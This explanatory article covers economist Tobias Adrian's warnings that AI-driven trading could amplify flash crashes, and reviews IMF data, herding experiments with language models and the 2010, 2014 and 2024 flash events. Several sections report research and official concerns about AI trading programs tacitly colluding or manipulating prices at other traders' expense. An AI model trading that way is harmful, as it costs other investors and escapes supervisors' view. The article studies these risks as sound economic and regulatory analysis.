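# Tobias Adrian on AI trading speed, flash events and market volatility

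## Adrian's warning about faster markets, 2024 to 2026

Tobias Adrian, an economist, ran financial-market work for nine years at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system. Between 2024 and 2026, he warned that although trading driven by artificial intelligence should make markets faster and cheaper to trade in on ordinary days, its speed could make prices swing more sharply under stress than they do now.

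Adrian became the IMF's Financial Counsellor and Director of its Monetary and Capital Markets Department in 2017, according to Financial Nigeria's *Tobias Adrian to leave the IMF in August*. He was previously a Senior Vice President of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and, according to his website, Associate Director of its Research and Statistics Group. He no longer runs the IMF department. Lawder reported for Reuters in June 2026 that he would step down on 31 August, and the IMF (2026) plans for Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank to take over on 4 January 2027. Jeffery's November 2026 interview, *The IMF’s Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*, describes him as an IMF adviser.

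In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. High-frequency trading is the fastest kind, with programs placing and cancelling many orders within fractions of a second. Adrian told the finance professor Itay Goldstein in an interview for Knowledge at Wharton that the most liquid American shares and government bonds already trade largely by algorithm, and that those algorithms rely mainly on machine learning, in which software infers its rules from data. Generative AI models, like those behind chatbots, came later and can read and write text and computer code. In agentic trading, AI systems would choose and execute trades with little or no human approval.

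The danger is a sudden loss of liquidity, which is the ease of trading a large amount quickly without moving the price much. A brief loss of liquidity can cause a flash event, a very large price move that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. The move can be down (a flash crash) or up (a flash rally).

### From faster reading to a flash crash

The argument has several steps, and Adrian makes only some of them himself. The first is that AI speeds up reading. A listed company's filing with the American securities regulator can run to a hundred pages, and a generative model can extract the important facts very quickly. Federal Reserve statements are shorter, but traders value speed there too. Adrian gave Goldstein both examples as improvements, since prices are better when they reflect news sooner. In June 2026 he made the point more generally, saying that AI can "compress the time between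 information, decision, and action".

Investors who learn things sooner can adjust their portfolios more often, and so trade more in total. The evidence for this comes from IMF staff. Abbas, Conde Vitureira and colleagues (2024) wrote *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the Global Financial Stability Report, the IMF's twice-yearly survey of financial risks. Adrian led the report and spoke to Goldstein of "our chapter", but he is not among its eleven authors. The figure that outsiders most often cite with his warning comes from a companion post, the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), which reports that AI-driven exchange-traded funds, which use AI to select and rebalance their holdings, replace them about once a month, compared with much less than once a year for a typical actively managed equity fund. In July 2026, Adrian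 cited "IMF analysis" on this link, but wrote only that some AI-based funds rebalance much faster than traditional ones.

Fast, frequent trading does not cause a crash on its own. If one fund's model sells while another's buys, the two orders meet and the price barely moves. The argument therefore depends on herding, where many traders buy or sell the same thing at the same time. In 2024, Abbas and colleagues raised the possibility that similar AI models may react to a shock in the same way, or may shut down when conditions become unfamiliar. Shutdowns also do damage because they leave fewer buyers. Adrian took up the first possibility in 2026, writing about swings that grow when many models respond to similar signals.

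After that, there are more shares for sale than buyers will take at current prices. Suppose buyers stand ready to take 10,000 shares at $100, another 10,000 at $99 and 10,000 more at $98. One fund that sells 5,000 shares gets $100 for all of them. If ten funds each sell 3,000 shares in the same second, they use up all of those offers, and the next seller has to accept a lower price. The price has overshot, because nothing about the company has changed, and it should recover once slower buyers notice. It may fall further first if the drop sets off more selling, as happens when funds that trade with borrowed money have to raise cash. Economists call such behaviour procyclical, because it strengthens the move already under way.

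Adrian goes straight from models reacting in parallel to flash crashes without explaining this last stage, which is ordinary market mechanics and applies equally to human sellers. The claim specific to AI is that models will be alike enough, and fast enough, to sell together before buyers can respond. This joint selling is also the easiest step to interrupt, and Adrian wrote in 2026 that well-governed AI could over time diversify decision-making, which would weaken herding.

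### Shanghai, September 2024

Adrian set out his view at length in *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Financial Markets and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2024), at the Bund Summit in Shanghai on 6 September 2024. He was hopeful on balance. He said technology had historically deepened markets and improved price discovery, the process by which trading brings a price into line with what people know, and had often dampened volatility in times of stress. He expected AI to continue that record.

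Adrian worried that price moves driven by AI might be faster and larger than anyone had planned for. Authorities would then have to review how much traders borrow and how much collateral they post. He acknowledged that quantitative trading had so far done only limited harm in sudden market disruptions, and pointed to the sell-off in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024, which he compared with the flash events of 2010 and 2014. He also worried about nonbank financial firms, such as hedge funds and proprietary trading firms, because they can adopt AI without intrusive supervision and regulators may not know how they fund themselves or what they are doing.

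Adrian was relaxed about autonomous trading. AI was already supplying inputs to humans' models, but sophisticated agents that devise and carry out trades without oversight still seemed far off to him. Market participants were uncomfortable with the idea and wanted a person in charge for reasons of regulation, risk management, liability and ethics.

The case was still tentative when Adrian discussed the staff chapter with Goldstein. He described generative AI in trading as an emerging area and doubted that high-frequency traders used it widely. Firms had told the IMF that it was good at proposing strategies and writing code. Adrian said that a person can check code a model has written but cannot trace a decision the model makes directly, a distinction that matters for controlling the risk. Nobody knew how well such models would cope with extreme events or structural changes that were not in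 their data. Asked whether AI might cause the next financial crisis, Adrian answered that it was "a little bit too early to say".

### Sintra and the blog post, summer 2026

By 30 June 2026, when Adrian spoke at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, agents had become central to the discussion. Adrian (2026), *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, begins with the familiar observation that models already drive a large share of trading in shares, currencies and the most liquid government bonds. Generative AI lets firms code a strategy, test it on past data and start trading with it sooner. They can also withdraw it sooner when it performs poorly.

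He then raised two concerns. The first was that the speed and automation of liquid markets may spread to assets that few people trade, including those that buyers and sellers trade directly with each other instead of on an exchange. Circuit breakers, which halt or limit trading when prices move too far too fast, may work less well there. The second was that fully agentic systems might collude, settling into prices that benefit them at other traders' expense, or increase systemic risk through their strategic responses to each other. Central banks and regulators may struggle to see this because the strategies change quickly and are opaque. Adrian presented both concerns as possibilities and gave no example of agentic systems behaving this way.

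On 23 July, the IMF's blog published Adrian's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*. Adrian (2026) wrote that AI's effect on trading had so far been evolutionary, but that large banks, asset managers and hedge funds were adopting it at a growing pace. His most specific prediction, also in the post, is that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from "many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information". A New Zealand website reprinted the post as *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*.

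A firm can hope to find a coding error of its own by testing its software before release, but a parallel reaction can happen even when every system does exactly what its designers intended. A supervisor who examined each system separately might find nothing wrong. Adrian therefore asks for closer monitoring of AI-driven strategies, maps of which strategies are likely to move together, and stress tests that include the interactions between models. He also warned that supervisors could make matters worse if their rules nudged firms towards the same few approved suppliers and similar models. Central Banking's *Central banks’ AI policies must ‘catch up’ with times* led with the charge that policy had fallen behind.

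As in Shanghai in 2024, Adrian in 2026 expected AI to help markets most of the time, thought speed was the main hazard, and wanted authorities to know more about who was using what. But he had become more pessimistic about markets under stress. In 2024 he had said technology often calmed them, whereas he now expected it to help in normal conditions and amplify stress in bad ones. His view of thinly traded assets shifted in a similar way. In Shanghai he had expected generative AI to make it easier for quantitative investors to enter emerging markets and corporate debt, which would probably improve liquidity but carry some risks to stability. At Sintra he focused on whether the safeguards in such markets would hold. He also now thought policymakers should prepare for autonomous agents, which had earlier been a distant prospect.

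### What Adrian expects markets to gain

Adrian attributes substantial benefits to the same features of AI trading that he warns about. He wrote in July 2026 that AI-driven execution can improve liquidity, lower transaction costs and speed up price discovery under normal conditions. Execution means carrying out an order once someone has decided to trade. A program that splits a large sale into small pieces and times them well gets a better average price, and the saving goes to the pension fund or other investor behind the order.

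AI improves price discovery most where information is tedious to read. Adrian gave the example of bond indentures, the long contracts that set out what a borrower owes and what happens if it fails to pay. Few investors read them closely, but a language model can read thousands, so the price may reflect a weak clause before a default exposes it. AI can also help risk managers analyse complex trading books and notice patterns they would otherwise miss.

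Because of these gains, Adrian said at Sintra that the task for policymakers was "not to slow innovation" but to see that good governance and supervision came with it. In an interview published the next day, *Policymakers Must Not Stifle AI*, Pinol reported him as saying that regulators should stay alert to the risks but avoid frameworks that look only at downside scenarios and end up stifling productivity.

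The benefits of AI trading are hard to weigh against the feared harm because lower trading costs occur every day and are easy to measure, while the harm would fall in a few bad hours that may be years apart. Low average costs are therefore weak evidence against the warning. One afternoon of extreme volatility also does little to show that AI has done more harm than good.

### AI traders and the shares of AI companies

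Adrian has also discussed whether shares in AI companies are overpriced, which he treated at Sintra as a separate question from trading speed. He noted that valuation pressures in broad American share indices had stood near the 95th percentile of their historical range earlier in 2026, before easing towards the 80th. He did not think the episode looked like a classic bubble so far, because earnings had been strong and investors were still distinguishing between firms, marking some chipmakers up and parts of the software industry down. He was troubled by debt, because large technology firms were financing about half of their AI investment in credit markets and the chips might be obsolete before the loans fell due.

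A fall in those shares would start with disappointing profits. It could last for months and never reverse, and it could happen even if every trader were human. A flash event starts with a rush of orders and is mostly over within hours. It can affect assets unrelated to technology, such as government bonds.

In October 2026, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) summarised the IMF's latest stability report in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. They named three growing risks: an "artificial intelligence-driven market correction", a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. By the first they meant a drop in the price of assets linked to the AI industry, though the phrase could be misread as a correction caused by AI trading, which was not among the three risks. They were concerned about faltering investment and about circular deals, in which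 AI firms finance one another. In 14 such deals since 2023, they counted about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, given in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue.

IMF staff ranked other dangers as more pressing in the autumn of 2026, and Adrian had written that summer that AI had not yet disrupted trading. Fast AI trading and a fall in AI shares could still combine in a single episode. If a large chipmaker reported bad results, many trading models would process the news in the same second, and Vamvakidis and Wu observe that investors have been borrowing to buy AI shares. Prices might then fall further at first than the results justified.

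## Evidence on whether AI-driven funds trade more, faster and alike

Most of the data behind Adrian's warning come from the IMF staff chapter of October 2024, which measures how often AI-driven funds trade and how quickly American share prices respond to news. Its evidence on whether AI traders act alike, which a flash crash depends on, is more limited and comes from interviews and simulations. Most of the relevant experiments came later.

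### How much AI-driven funds trade

A fund's turnover is the share of its portfolio that it replaces in a given period. American funds calculate annual turnover by dividing the smaller of their total purchases and total sales by the average value of their holdings. A fund that holds $100 million on average, buys $60 million of shares and sells $50 million has a turnover of 50 percent. Using the smaller number excludes most of the trading a fund does only because investors have added or withdrawn money.

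An AI-driven exchange-traded fund (ETF) that replaces its holdings about once a month has a turnover of roughly 1,200 percent a year. Benjamin Mosk and Puja Singh, two of Abbas's colleagues, put this at more than fifty times the turnover of other active ETFs in slides from May 2025. That would mean an ordinary active ETF replaces less than a quarter of its portfolio in a year.

The gap is very large, but it reflects trading over months, while a flash event lasts minutes or hours. A fund that rebuilt its whole portfolio on the first trading day of each month would report annual turnover near 1,200 percent even if it ignored all news in between. High turnover therefore shows that these funds trade a lot, but not that they react quickly.

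AI-driven funds do not always trade more. In a footnote, the IMF chapter cites a 2022 study by Chen and Ren, who found that AI-powered mutual funds beat their human-managed peers partly because they had lower turnover. Chen and Ren studied mutual funds and the IMF staff studied ETFs, so both findings can be true. Together they suggest that how often an AI-driven fund trades depends on the strategy its designers chose.

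For Adrian's purposes, it matters more whether such funds trade most heavily when markets are already under strain. The staff plotted the monthly turnover of three AI-driven ETFs in the first half of 2020 alongside the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in American shares. All three funds traded more in March, when the pandemic hit markets, and the staff called this some evidence of procyclical behaviour.

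The chart is weak evidence because it covers only three funds in one episode and includes no human-managed funds for comparison. Human managers also had good reason to rearrange their portfolios that month. The turnover measure is flawed too, because the staff divided each fund's trading by its assets at the end of the month. If a fund trades $50 million of shares every month and its assets fall from $100 million to $80 million, its turnover rises from 50 to 62.5 percent even though it trades the same amount.

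Turnover also doesn't show the direction of trades. An equity fund that stays fully invested buys about as much as it sells, so a burst of turnover might mean it swapped airline shares for software shares. That would push some prices down and others up, with little effect on the market as a whole. The IMF's companion post went further than the chapter and linked the March 2020 figures to possible herd-like selling. Showing that would have required data on what each fund sold and whether the others sold the same shares at the same time.

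The funds are also too small to move the American market. They held less than $1 billion in 2024. With $1 billion of assets and holdings that turn over twelve times a year, they would buy $12 billion of shares a year, or about $48 million per trading day, and sell a similar amount. Hundreds of billions of dollars of American shares change hands on a typical day. Even at $200 billion a day, the funds would account for about one dollar in every 4,000 spent on shares. If they had grown tenfold since 2024, they would still account for only about a quarter of one percent.

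A February 2025 report by the European Securities and Markets Authority, which Mosk and Singh summarise, found that funds promoting their use of AI were a small share of the European fund industry, and that asset managers used language models mainly to support human decisions.

AI-driven ETFs are useful to researchers because they publish their holdings and say that they use AI. Hedge funds and proprietary trading firms disclose much less and probably use more AI. Trading firms on the Euronext exchange told the Dutch markets regulator, which the IMF chapter quotes, that 80 to 100 percent of their trading algorithms used machine learning in some way. Some of those algorithms only produce forecasts for another program or a person to act on, but the figure still suggests that the ETFs are a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of AI trading. The ETFs' small size is therefore no reason to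 dismiss Adrian's concern, which also gets little support from their turnover.

### How fast prices respond to the Federal Reserve

The evidence on speed covers the whole market. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes three weeks after each of its interest-rate meetings. They are long, and a small change of wording can matter. No person can read them in 15 seconds, so if share prices move in the right direction within that time, software has probably read them.

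IMF staff treated the change in the S&P 500 index over the 15 minutes after each release as the market's settled response. They then measured the share of that change that occurred in each of the first three 15-second intervals. If the index was up 0.1 percent after 15 seconds and 0.4 percent after 15 minutes, a quarter of the change had come in the first interval. A negative share would mean that the index had moved in the opposite direction during that interval. The staff kept only releases that were followed by a move of more than 0.2 percent at the 15-minute mark, which left 15 from before the 2017 dividing line and 15 from after it.

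According to the IMF's post, the move at 15 seconds had no apparent relation to the move at 15 minutes in the earlier group, but the two were more often in the same direction in the later group. The IMF chapter makes a similar claim for the first 45 seconds as a whole.

Markets may well have begun to react faster to the minutes, though with only 15 releases on each side, the difference could be due to chance. It is much harder to attribute the change to language models. The staff divided the releases at the publication of the 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But that paper was about machine translation, and no capable general-purpose model was on sale when it appeared. ChatGPT was released only in late 2022, so many of the releases in the later group came before traders had much use for language models. Simpler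 programs that count words or compare a new document with the last one were already available. Trading connections also became faster over the same years, and the pandemic and the inflation that followed changed what investors looked for in the minutes.

A better test would compare how prices respond to the minutes with how they respond to news that takes no reading, such as the monthly unemployment rate. If prices now respond faster to both, faster computers would be enough to explain the change. If only the response to long documents has improved, and the improvement dates from when trading firms adopted language models, the case that AI caused it would be much stronger.

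Even a sound result would support only the hopeful half of Adrian's view, because a price that moves in the right direction sooner is a sign of better price discovery. If the index overshot, it would move further in the first seconds than it had by the 15-minute mark, and then come back. The staff reported an improvement in direction and did not report overshooting.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

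Many people in the industry fear that AI traders will act alike. IMF staff received detailed responses from 27 firms and other organisations working on AI in markets, and herding and market concentration were among the risks respondents named most often. They worried most about a future in which many firms build strategies on the same open-source models and train them on data from the same suppliers. These are informed opinions about the future, and the staff had no trading records to check them against.

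In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 study with language models in place of human traders. In the original study, Cipriani and Guarino had 32 finance professionals in London trade an imaginary asset. Hansen and Lee used four models, all since superseded: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon.

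The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private hint, either good news or bad, which is right 70 percent of the time. Traders take turns, and everyone sees whether the last one bought, sold or did nothing. After each turn, the price adjusts to what that trade suggests about the asset's value. The traders say in advance what they would do with either hint, which shows whether they are using it. Hansen and Lee count a trader as herding only if it would ignore its own hint and follow the majority of earlier trades.

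In the simpler version of the game, where following the hint is always the best choice, the models followed it in 61 percent of decisions and the professionals in 46 percent. In the other version, the price adjusts slowly because the market does not know whether there has been any news. A trader who sees several others buy may therefore do better by buying too, even if the hint suggests otherwise. The models still followed their hints in 97 percent of decisions, compared with 51 percent for the professionals.

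Their explanations show why. In one round, the price had reached 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a white hint made the asset worth 70, since there was a 70 percent chance of 100, and that a blue hint made it worth 30, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. Its arithmetic was correct, but it ignored the other traders, whose earlier purchases were evidence of good news. Given those purchases, the asset was worth 96 with a white hint and 83 with a blue one, so buying was right in both cases.

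The models followed the crowd more often once Hansen and Lee told them when doing so would be profitable. They still followed it in only 47 percent of decisions, although following was the best choice in about 82 percent. The table gives the results for the version in which herding can be profitable, from the update that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented in June.

| Share of decisions | Finance professionals | AI, basic instructions | AI told when herding pays |
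|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own hint | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed the crowd whatever the hint | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Other, including not trading | 43% | 3% | 34% |

The models' average winnings rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the game's currency. A trading firm would adjust its models to get similar gains if it could. Firms might do this badly, because in a real market no one can tell a model exactly when the crowd is right, but they would still have an incentive to make their models herd more than the untuned ones did.

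Hansen and Lee conclude that AI trading might produce fewer bubbles. That is reasonable for bubbles caused by imitation, but Adrian worries that many models will respond to the same information in the same way, which can happen without imitation. The results are less reassuring about that risk. In the version of the game with uncertain news, three of the four models followed their hint every time. Their trades still differed, because each trader got a separate hint and some hints were wrong. A central bank announcement gives everyone the same hint at once, so traders who always followed their hints would all place the same order. The professionals, who followed their hints only half the time, would have been more divided.

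One variation shows shared error even more clearly. Hansen and Lee reversed the usual colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, and said so in the instructions. Claude 3.5 then bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision. Claude 3.7 was unaffected, so better models may make fewer mistakes of this kind. But if many firms had been using Claude 3.5, they would all have been wrong in the same direction. Hansen and Lee say they did not set out to study markets where everyone uses the same model, but this result suggests that such markets should be studied.

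Other experiments give conflicting results on how rationally language models trade. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues used a well-known game in which people reliably bid an asset far above its value before the price collapses. Language models kept the price near that value and produced only weak bubbles, whether the traders were all copies of one model or a mix of different models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) used a similar market and found behaviour much closer to the biases economists have documented in people. Its models also acted on their forecasts more consistently than people do. That could matter in a sell-off, because people who expect a fall often hesitate, which spreads out the selling.

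Direct evidence on whether AI investors act alike is mixed. In price-forecasting experiments by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which Hansen and Lee cite, language models gave less varied answers than people, and Hansen and Lee saw the same pattern in their own results. By contrast, *Ex Machina* found that language models held differing beliefs when deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund, where investors who leave late may bear the costs of those who left early. These differences made the models harder to predict and worse at coordinating. Simpler learning programs coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Whether AI investors act together seems to depend on the kind of AI and the decision they face.

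### Collusion and manipulation among learning algorithms

Those simpler programs learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions, measure what each one earns and repeat the profitable ones. In the most common form, Q-learning, the program keeps a table of estimated profits for each action in each market condition. It updates the estimate after each trade and experiments less over time.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several AI trading programs each have private information about an asset. Competing traders with the same information normally trade on it aggressively, which moves the price against them and reduces their joint profit. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively, as a cartel would, and earned more than competitive traders would. Dou, Goldstein and Ji thank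 Adrian, among many others, for comments on the paper.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that the programs reached this outcome in two ways. When there was little random trading, each program learned that a large order would push the price past a certain point and that the others would then respond aggressively. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs wrongly learned to avoid aggressive orders. After such an order lost money by bad luck, a program would lower its estimate of how profitable these orders were and stop placing them, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. Goldstein calls the second way "artificial stupidity".

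In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be a secret agreement without any agreement or intent. The objection matters more to a court than to a supervisor worried about stability, because the market has less liquidity and prices contain less information whether or not the trading counts as collusion.

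*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, October 2026) also casts doubt on the idea that the programs police one another. Tran and Yu made copies of a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for a single period, and watched whether its rival retaliated. With a moderate amount of random trading, Q-learning programs had moved 86 percent of the way from competition to a cartel, but the rival did not react and the cheating was profitable. With little random trading, the rival did respond, though too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. So the programs behaved alike mostly because each had separately learned the same mistake. This is close to what Adrian describes, because the programs behaved alike without coordinating, but they traded too little, while a flash crash requires a rush of orders.

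Tran and Yu also tested language models and found a weakness that matters more directly for markets under stress. A sensible trader places smaller orders in a thin market, where each order moves the price further. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, largely failed to adjust. On a scale where 0 is competitive trading, 1 is a cartel and negative numbers mean excessive aggression, it scored 1.37 in a deep market and minus 5.1 in a thin one. If many traders used a model like this, they would keep selling at full size as buyers disappeared. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 scored close to 0 in both markets, so firms can avoid the problem by choosing and testing their models well.

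Two other simulations produced unstable prices. The IMF chapter uses one by Fan, Pelger and Yu, and Markus Pelger was also an outside adviser to the chapter. In this simulation, one well-informed program had an eighth of the market's buying power, and a varying number of uninformed programs shared the rest. The informed program could start a trend that the others kept going, which produced a small bubble. This was most likely with two uninformed programs. Adding more programs of the same general type made manipulation harder and moved the price closer to the asset's true value.

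In the other, which Goldstein describes from further work with Dou and Ji, the programs could plan ahead. When good news arrived, they bought together, pushed the price above what the news justified, and sold to traders who buy whatever is rising. This is the sort of amplification Adrian fears, but it comes from the programs following their most profitable strategy rather than from many systems simply reacting to the same headline.

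### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets more easily than results from experiments on people. He says people may behave differently when they know they are in a laboratory, but this does not affect an algorithm. That is fair for a Q-learning program, which uses only its table of profits. It is less convincing for language models, whose answers depend on how a task is worded, as the reversed colours showed. Their training data may also include the published studies that the experiments imitate.

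The larger difficulty is that the simulated markets differ from real ones. Simulated traders usually face the same few rivals under fixed rules for long enough to settle into a pattern. Real trading firms change their models, limit their losses and switch systems off, and they compete with people who have other information and other reasons to trade. None of the experiments includes forced selling by funds that have borrowed too much, which often turns a fall into a crash. The simulated traders also take turns or act in fixed rounds, so the experiments cannot show what happens when thousands of orders arrive within a second.

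Goldstein notes that researchers do not know which traders use which algorithms, so market data cannot yet fill the gap. After a sudden fall, researchers can see what was sold and when, but not how many of the sellers were using similar models.

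## Comparison with the flash events of 2010, 2014 and 2024

When Adrian spoke in Shanghai in September 2024, no inquiry had traced a flash event to modern AI, so he reasoned from episodes in which simpler programs did much of the trading. He named three: the crash in American shares on 6 May 2010, the rally in US Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014, and the fall in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024.

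As of early December 2026, no official inquiry or careful study is known to have attributed a flash event to AI traders, and officials still discuss what such traders might do. In June, Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, reported deputy governor Sarah Breeden's concern that agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported a similar warning from her colleague Jonathan Hall in November.

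Some websites blame AI for particular crashes. AMBCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, attributes the October 2025 crypto crash to AI bots that misread market signals, but it offers a commentator's interpretation rather than an analysis of trading records. *AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident*, a blog post by the software vendor CallSphere, says American regulators blamed AI agents for a 2.3 percent drop in the S&P 500 in March 2026. No known statement from a regulator supports this. The post also puts the losses at about $500 million, but a drop of that size would erase more than $1 trillion in market value.

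### American shares, 6 May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices had fallen more than 4 percent. They then fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the joint report of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which TraderPlanet excerpted.

The SEC and CFTC traced the crash to a single order. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500, to protect shares it owned against a fall. The futures were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly that meant selling. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official findings at length.

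High-frequency traders first bought many of these contracts, then sold them, and then traded heavily with one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the worst 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

All this trading made volume a poor measure of how much the market could absorb, but the seller's program based its sales on volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though no new buyer has arrived. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this sped up the sale and probably made the price fall further.

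By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and unfilled buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover. Disruption continued in individual shares and ETFs, where more than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m.

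Kirilenko and his co-authors had records of every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before, including the accounts on each side. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the earlier days. Their normal behaviour included buying as prices rose and selling as prices fell, second by second. Together, high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. Kyle concludes that high-frequency traders were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

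Others have challenged the official account. American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that day, but three academics thought his orders were unlikely to have caused the crash, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Accounts also differ on how aggressively the mutual fund company's program sold. The data firm Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, while a 2016 study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were for immediate sale.

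### US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

The 2014 event was a flash rally in US Treasuries. At 9:33 a.m. the yield on the ten-year note began to fall from 2.02 percent. It reached 1.86 percent about six minutes later and was back at 1.99 percent five minutes after that. Because bond prices rise when yields fall, the drop corresponds to a price rise of roughly 1.4 percent, which is extraordinary for the world's most liquid government bond market on a morning with no major news.

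Staff from five American agencies found no single cause in their joint report (U.S. Treasury, 2015). Weak retail sales figures at 8:30 a.m. had pushed the yield down by 0.11 percentage points, although past reactions suggested a fall of about 0.02. Investors who had borrowed to bet on higher interest rates were also closing those bets, which meant buying. These facts help explain why prices rose that morning, but not the sudden rise and fall an hour later. No group of investors changed its overall position much during those 12 minutes, and the staff found no exceptionally large order or sign of a system error.

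They did find that the market had become thin. The quantity of ten-year notes that traders offered to buy or sell at posted prices had dropped to about a fifth of its usual level. Proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by program, kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered smaller amounts. Banks, which relied more on people, quoted worse prices and at times offered almost nothing for sale. Both were limiting their own risk, which reduced the market's liquidity.

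As the price rose, some of the proprietary firms' programs bought aggressively, adding to positions they already held. Others kept selling to those buyers, and trading continued without gaps between one price and the next. Automation therefore both amplified the move and helped keep the market open. The rally would probably have been far sharper if every program had bought this way.

The reversal may have involved a shared signal. Traders in Treasury futures could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the market. As prices climbed, large sell orders placed earlier came into view, and prices turned at about the same time. Most of those orders never traded. The staff noted the timing but did not conclude that the appearance of the orders caused the turn.

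### Japanese and American shares, 5 August 2024

Adrian found the August 2024 sell-off especially instructive. He relayed reports that sophisticated hedge funds had made it worse by acting at once when their algorithms detected falling prices and a jump in volatility. If those reports are accurate, this is the closest of his three examples to the danger he sees in AI, though it also has the weakest evidence about the role of algorithms.

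Japan's TOPIX share index fell 12 percent that Monday and the S&P 500 fell 3 percent. By Friday, the S&P 500 had recovered fully and the TOPIX had recovered most of its loss. A recovery over several days is too slow for a flash event in the usual sense, but the accompanying spike in the VIX volatility index was over within hours.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, published the best early account of the August 2024 turbulence ten days before Adrian's speech. In *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) trace its start to a rise in Japanese interest rates and disappointing American employment figures on 2 August. They consider this news fairly minor and think the reaction was so large because many investors had borrowed heavily while markets were calm.

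Many investors had made carry trades, borrowing yen at low interest rates to buy assets with higher returns elsewhere. Suppose an investor borrows 150 million yen when a dollar costs 150 yen, and puts the resulting $1 million into an asset that earns 5 percent more a year than the loan costs. If the yen strengthens to 142.5 per dollar, repaying the loan takes about $1,053,000. The extra $53,000 wipes out a year's gain, and an investor with little spare cash may have to sell at once. Aquilina and his co-authors put yen carry trades at roughly $250 billion before the turmoil, and think the true figure was probably higher.

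Lenders and clearinghouses then demanded more margin, the cash or securities that traders post against losses. Japan's securities clearinghouse raised its initial margin requirement by 60 to 80 percent for investors betting on higher share indices. Bitcoin and Ethereum lost up to 20 percent during the episode, which suggests some investors were selling unrelated assets to raise cash.

This account gives some support to the reports Adrian passed on. Momentum funds, which buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, may also have amplified the turmoil, and many of them trade by formula. But the BIS economists think many of these funds had already switched in July to betting on a stronger yen. BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024) found that hedge funds had become more exposed to the markets at the centre of the turmoil, but its data do not cover early August. No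 public trading record shows how much of the selling came from algorithms that spotted a trend and how much from funds that needed cash, such as those that had to meet margin calls regardless of what their models predicted.

The volatility signal was unreliable. Before the American share market opened, the VIX rose 180 percent to almost 66, a level it had otherwise reached only in 2008 and March 2020. The index is based on options on the S&P 500, which investors buy partly as insurance against a fall. For each option, it uses the midpoint between the prices at which dealers offer to buy and sell, whether or not anyone trades.

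Todorov and Vilkov (2024) explain in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* how this can exaggerate fear. Suppose a dealer will buy an option for 5 cents and sell it for 15, so the midpoint is 10. If the dealer then worries that everyone will want to buy and raises those prices to 10 and 30 cents, the midpoint doubles to 20 without any trades. On 5 August, options that insure against a large fall in the market accounted for about 86 percent of the spike, and some had very wide gaps between their two prices. The gaps narrowed when regular trading began and more orders arrived. The VIX ended the day near 39.

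Cboe, which runs the index, partly disagreed. It acknowledged that thin early trading had played a role but considered the surge justified by fears that the turmoil would spread, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s fear gauge spike isn’t that surprising in panicked market* (2024). Both explanations can be true, because a reading of 39 still meant investors were very worried.

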